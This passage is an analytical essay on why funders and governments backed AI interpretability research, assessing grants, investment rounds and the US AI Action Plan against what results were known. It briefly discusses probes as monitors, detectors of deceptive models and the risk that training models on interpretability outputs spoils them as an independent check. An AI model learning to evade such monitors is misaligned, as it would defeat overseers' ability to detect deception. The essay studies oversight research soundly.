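Interpretability is easy to explain to investors and officials. When Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures described AI models as "notoriously nondeterministic black boxes" and said Goodfire was "cracking open that box", according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). People can understand that description without knowing what a sparse autoencoder is. A claim that a probe reduces missed attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate is less exciting, though it is much better evidence of usefulness.

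AI companies have another reason to favour interpretability, since they can fund it without slowing their work on models. Amodei opened his essay by comparing AI progress to a bus that nobody can stop but people can still steer. He doubted that companies could slow down to address a risk, even in democratic countries, because AI makes so much money. Interpretability suits a company that holds this view, particularly if it also expects to sell the results.

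Segerie suspected that some safety research exists partly to make the big companies' other work look legitimate, though he noted this was not specific to interpretability. He offered no direct evidence about any company's motives. He also worried that the field reinforces the idea that people must build dangerous AI and then make it safe, when they could choose not to build it.

Amodei's essay doesn't entirely fit this suspicion. He wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, and thought they might use part of that time for interpretability research before building the most powerful systems. He also advised developers to be very hesitant about training their main models on the output of interpretability tools, because that would undermine the tools as an independent check. A company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to suggest either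 restriction. Still, this doesn't show that Anthropic would have spent as much on interpretability if the research had required it to delay its products.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration made interpretability an official priority in July 2025. The first part of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the heading "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" and later includes "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". A government that dislikes regulation can support both, because interpretability is a way to pursue safety through research instead of rules.

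Amodei had made it easy for officials to take this position by arguing that the field was too young for governments to require companies to scan their models. He preferred a rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

Groups with different politics supported work on interpretability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* put the call for investment in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the plan and saw a bipartisan consensus behind many of its provisions. The Federation of American Scientists had already proposed that the government favour interpretable systems when buying AI, especially for high-stakes uses. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, complained in its 2025 piece *America's AI Action Plan* that the plan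 still left a gap on interpretability. To explain why the subject mattered, it quoted an Anthropic post describing models as black boxes.

This is good evidence that interpretability appealed to policymakers, and it came four months after Google DeepMind's team had cut back on sparse autoencoders. But the heading also covers control and robustness, so it doesn't show a preference for interpretability over those fields, and it gives no funding amount. When the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) prepared for a hearing that January, it was still asking what might hinder the plan's recommendations. Official enthusiasm may have made interpretability more respectable without bringing researchers much money.

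### What each explanation predicts

Besides evidence and appeal, grantmakers' familiarity with the field and the supply of trained applicants could explain the funding. A grantmaker who used to do interpretability research can judge proposals in that field more quickly and confidently than proposals in another. If training programmes have produced many interpretability researchers, a funder that backs the best proposals it receives will support a lot of interpretability work.

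| Explanation | Prediction about terms | Prediction about sums |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety payoff | Funders add comparisons after weak results and favour methods that have won | Rise after strong results, fall after weak ones |
| Appeal | Funders have little reason to add demanding comparisons | Grow whatever the results |
| Grantmakers' familiarity | Calls favour subjects the staff know well | Change when the staff change |
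| Supply of trained applicants | Calls suit the people already available | Follow the number of good applicants, after a delay |

Even a funder guided by evidence should not have dropped the field after one disappointing paper. Suppose it begins with a 10% estimate that interpretability will eventually produce a reliable detector of deception. Suppose also that a bad early result has a 60% chance of appearing if the field will succeed and a 90% chance if it won't (again, invented numbers). The funder should then update its odds:

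new odds = old odds × P(bad result | success) / P(bad result | failure)

The odds fall from 1/9 to 1/9 × 0.6/0.9, or about 0.074, a probability of 6.9%. Three independent results like this would reduce the probability to 3.2%. If the funder kept spending proportional to the probability, it would cut spending by about a third after one bad result and two-thirds after three.

Many of the bad results from early 2025 were about sparse autoencoders, so they were far from independent evidence about the whole field. A funder could reasonably have responded with a modest cut or a shift towards other white-box methods. This makes it hard to show that a funder ignored the evidence unless it kept funding work on sparse autoencoders.

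### Four decisions and what funders knew

The four funding decisions are more informative alongside what was public when each was made.

| Decision | What was known | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fast grants, December 2023 | Readable features, hardly any comparisons, and strong criticism | Cannot tell |
| Open Philanthropy's call, 2025 | Few wins over black-box methods, and steering losing to prompting | Evidence for the terms, with some familiarity |
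| Schmidt Sciences' pilot, early 2026 | Probes useful as monitors, white-box auditing tools behind black-box ones | Mostly evidence |
| Goodfire's $150 million round, February 2026 | The same, plus commercial and scientific uses | Commercial prospects, appeal, or both |

When OpenAI announced its fast grants in December 2023, it had almost no test results to go on, so a bet made ahead of proof would have looked the same as a decision based on interpretability's appeal. Casper and Segerie had already published their objections, so OpenAI could have asked applicants for a comparison with black-box methods, and it didn't. That is weak evidence that appeal influenced the decision. But OpenAI didn't ask for such comparisons in its other research directions either, and a call designed to bring in newcomers quickly may simply have had few conditions.

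OpenAI had interpretability researchers of its own, so it may have favoured the field because it was familiar. The supply of trained applicants is a less plausible explanation, because OpenAI particularly wanted people who had never worked on alignment.

Between 2021 and its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy moved from pure reverse-engineering to applications that had to be compared with a baseline. The appeal of interpretability alone would not explain why a funder set a stricter test for research it liked. The call also came before Google DeepMind decided to cut back, so Open Philanthropy was not just following a well-known team.

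Familiarity must have played some part, because Open Philanthropy admitted that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. But it probably wasn't the main influence, since only one of the seven model transparency areas received a star. People who know a field well may also be better at spotting its weak parts.

The terms of the awards are more helpful than the sums. Without a breakdown of the awards, outsiders can't rule out that Open Philanthropy tightened its terms while increasing the total amount it awarded.

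**The Schmidt pilot.** The pilot's baseline rule and its limits on sparse autoencoder research fit what was known by early 2026.

Schmidt Sciences was less consistent on steering, which it kept as a main direction despite poor results elsewhere. Its invitation to submit negative results makes this easier to defend, because it suggests the funder wanted to know whether steering works. Calling interpretability "uniquely promising" overstated the evidence.

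Whether the pilot's results lead Schmidt Sciences to make the larger investment it mentioned, and what results it regards as good enough, will be more informative than how it designed the call. Grantees have to report on their progress and meet programme officers, but Schmidt Sciences says that these meetings are "not evaluative".

Investors' behaviour best fits the view that interpretability's appeal drove funding. Goodfire's rounds kept growing while sparse autoencoders, the basis of its first product, kept performing worse than simpler methods. Goodfire announced its $50 million round about a month after Google DeepMind's team published its decision to cut back. In the announcement, Amodei still called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

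Goodfire said its latest funding round would pay for using interpretability to design models, which is close to what Amodei had warned developers about. Goodfire has some evidence that it can avoid the problem, but investors who followed the safety argument closely should at least have hesitated.

However, investors could also judge Goodfire by its scientific results, partners and wider platform, and could have done so carefully without considering deceptive models at all. The funding round is therefore good evidence that safety results did not motivate the investment, but it doesn't show whether investors were responding to a good story or to good commercial prospects.

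### Where the explanations overlap

Under all four explanations, interpretability would have received money before 2025, so the early grants aren't evidence for one explanation over another. Spending in 2026 isn't either, because once probes had worked in Gemini, a funder guided by evidence had grounds to spend more, and a funder guided by appeal would have spent more anyway. The most informative period was 2025, when most results were bad, but that year's grant records are too incomplete to show what funders did with their money.

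Evidence and familiarity can also lead funders to set the same terms. Grantmakers who have worked on interpretability know which comparisons it tends to lose, and may insist on a baseline for that reason. Familiarity may matter to company leaders as well. In this year's talks with Goodfire, Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman may have valued the research, trusted a former employee, or both.

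The supply of applicants depends partly on the field's appeal. Many people entered interpretability in 2023 because they enjoyed it or had met enthusiastic researchers. Within a few years, some of them were applying for grants, mentoring newcomers or assessing proposals. Even a completely impartial grantmaker choosing the best application in 2025 could have funded more interpretability work because students had found the field attractive two years earlier.

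The supply explanation does not fit the size of the grants well, however. About a fifth of technical safety researchers worked on interpretability in 2025, but the field's share of grant money seems to have been well below that. Appeal does not fit well either, because if grantmakers had been as captivated by the subject as Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, they should have given it a much larger share. Appeal seems to explain trainees' choices, venture investment and official statements better than it explains philanthropic spending.

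Renewals would be a much better test. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences both asked grantees to compare their methods with baselines, so within a few years each should have some projects that beat their baselines and some that didn't. If both groups get further money for the same method at about the same rate, the baselines made little difference. Either funder could publish the two rates without naming any grantee, but neither has yet.
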